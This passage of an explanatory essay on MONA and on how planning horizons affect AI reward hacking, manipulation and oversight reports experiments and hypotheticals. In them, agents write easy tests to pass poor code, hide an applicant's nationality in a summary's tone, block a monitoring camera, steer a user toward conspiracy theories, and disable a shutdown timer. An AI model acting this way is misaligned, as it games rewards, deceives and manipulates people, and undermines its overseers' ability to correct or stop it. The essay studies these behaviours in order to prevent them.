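| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | Earned less reward in training but wrote better code, judged by independent tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Ignored nationality and decided about as well as possible without it |
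| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches and ends the round | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, so the difference in results came from whether the second step's reward also affected the training of the first. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when the cheating needs two steps and the designers know where it will occur. But the tasks were artificial. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In the programming task, the experimenters told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve during training.

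### Horizons between one step and the whole task

Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons in the camera task, counting rewards for a limited number of steps and using approval to represent what came after. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, and one with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task. Even with large errors, agents with some longer horizons did the task well without blocking the camera.

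This suggests a compromise, but a designer would have to find the right range of horizons. Cheating was easy to see in the experiment, but the overseer may not be able to recognize it in the cases MONA is meant for. The designer therefore couldn't simply lengthen the horizon until cheating appeared and then shorten it again.

A longer horizon also doesn't always increase reward or risk. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small world in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the choice that looks better over two steps turns out badly in the third. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first part of a trick without planning the rest, if that part is rewarded immediately.

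The length of a step also matters. If a whole reply counts as one step, a chatbot can make a long deceptive argument within it, and MONA gives no protection. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm.

### What the short horizon costs

MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, because nobody would have approved it.

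The loss depends on how good the approval is. If the approval equals the value of having an expert take over after the current action, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. In practice the approval will be less accurate than that. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

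Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model supplying the approval. In the original experiment's published data, an agent in the camera task cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor performance may be due more to the short training than to learned approval. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat.

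Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted assistant. A language model has already learned from human writing how people make and carry out long plans. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might pursue a multi-step trick that the training never encouraged. Thornley's theorem concerns the preferences an agent ends up with, so using a return discount of zero during training doesn't settle whether the theorem applies to the trained agent.

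### When a short horizon prevents unwanted influence

The horizon also affects whether an assistant gains from changing a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose evaluations can change, partly because of what the assistant does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100 to him as long as the system keeps showing them.

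If doing nothing is worth 0 and the system counts Bob's evaluation at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories scores above 0 only if the system counts at least three steps. With a geometric discount, it scores above 0 if γ is above 0.5. A myopic system therefore doesn't show them to him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if permanent influence can make a person give higher ratings, on average in the long run, than they ever would without it, then a sufficiently long horizon always makes the influence worthwhile.

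A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence, because it gives little weight to later harm. Clickbait attracts readers now but makes them trust the system less in future. Suppose a misleading headline raises a reader's engagement by 1 now and lowers it by 0.5 at every later step. The headline then increases total discounted engagement if γ is below about 0.67. Avoiding the conspiracy theories requires a γ below 0.5 and avoiding the headline requires one above 0.67, so no single discount factor prevents both. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

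The same problem occurs with risks that could end the task for good. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that an agent with a limited budget can take more risks when its horizon is short, even though the person it works for cares about the longer term. Suppose a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the task. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the risk, while one that always looks three steps ahead chooses the safe action because ending the task would forfeit more future reward.

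The timing of the evaluation can matter more than the horizon. If the system asks for Bob's rating after the first conspiracy theory has changed his mind, the rating is already positive, so even a one-step horizon gives the system an incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with RLHF, where a flattering or misleading reply can improve its own rating in a single turn. This is single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent.

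Shortening the horizon also removes incentives for influence that people want. A tutor or therapist often needs many sessions to change how somebody thinks, and an assistant trained with a shorter horizon may never learn to do the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the horizon can help manage influence but can't by itself separate good influence from bad.

### Who takes the long view?

The two discounts from the beginning seem to offer a simple way for an assistant to protect a person's influence over a long time while optimizing only over a short one. Setting the look-ahead discount λ close to 1 makes the lasting effects of a choice count, and setting the return discount γ to 0 means each action is credited only for the person's influence at the present moment.

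That combination protects less than it appears to. Thirty minutes after the person starts soaking the beans, the robot no longer counts that choice and can empty the bowl without penalty. Like the myopic assistant in the gridworld, it also has no reason to do work, such as clearing the worktop, that helps only later choices.

Combining γ = 0 with a long look-ahead isn't reliably safe either. Suppose a timer will switch the robot off after thirty minutes, and its replacement will empty the bowl, which the robot would have left alone. If the robot disables the timer in the minute when the person makes the choice, it preserves 0.97 bits of influence at λ = 0.999. It gains from avoiding shutdown even with γ = 0, because the long look-ahead includes distant consequences in the present reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates influence from states that actually occurred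 later, which makes the reward depend on outcomes in this way. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

MONA avoids this by requiring the overseer to judge an action without observing its consequences. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a second model that they didn't train further. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed that model, and nationality affected the decisions again. This result is in some tension with the shopping experiment, where ratings given after the outcome made chatbots more honest. Farquhar and colleagues respond that feedback after the outcome addresses deception within a single step but can reward plans that take several steps. For very capable future systems, they would rather use foresight and deal with single-step deception by other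 means.

An overseer who predicts influence could fill both gaps in the kitchen example. They could disapprove of emptying the bowl because they remember the morning's choice, and approve of the first minute of clearing the worktop because they expect the person to have more room later. They would still need to decide how much later influence counts, since the worktop is worth clearing at γ = 0.99 per minute but not at γ = 0.9. This moves the choice of horizon from the assistant to the overseer, with the advantage that the overseer can judge each case by its natural timescale, such as the time until dinner, instead of applying one discount to everything.

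The person could be the overseer. The assistant then follows their priorities and has no reason to learn plans they wouldn't endorse. But approving every step takes time, and people can't always foresee the consequences, as the shopping experiment showed. An expert or a more capable AI system may foresee more of them, but the person then depends on that overseer's view of which of the person's options are worth keeping. A capable predictor can also recommend a plan without revealing why it works. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan task, such a predictor might detect the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the cheating.

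The case for letting the assistant itself plan far ahead is strongest when no overseer can predict the consequences well but they eventually show up in a reliable measure, as the trust lost through clickbait does. The case is also stronger when the assistant has little influence over people or its own shutdown. Thornley notes that MuZero, a game-playing program, presumably doesn't represent the fact that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them, so how far ahead it plans doesn't affect whether they can. A household robot or an assistant with access to someone's email has many more ways to interfere.

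Designers who need some planning but want to limit it can use a window of a few steps and rely on approval to account for anything later. Under a geometric discount, a large enough payoff can still matter after any delay. At γ = 0.9, a gain of 100,000 a hundred steps away is worth about 2.7 now, whereas a window of a few steps gives it no weight. The window is an imperfect limit because the assistant gets a new one at each step, and what it expects to do later can affect its choice now. Farquhar and colleagues expect these indirect effects to be less dangerous than planning over the whole task, but say the effects are hard to predict.
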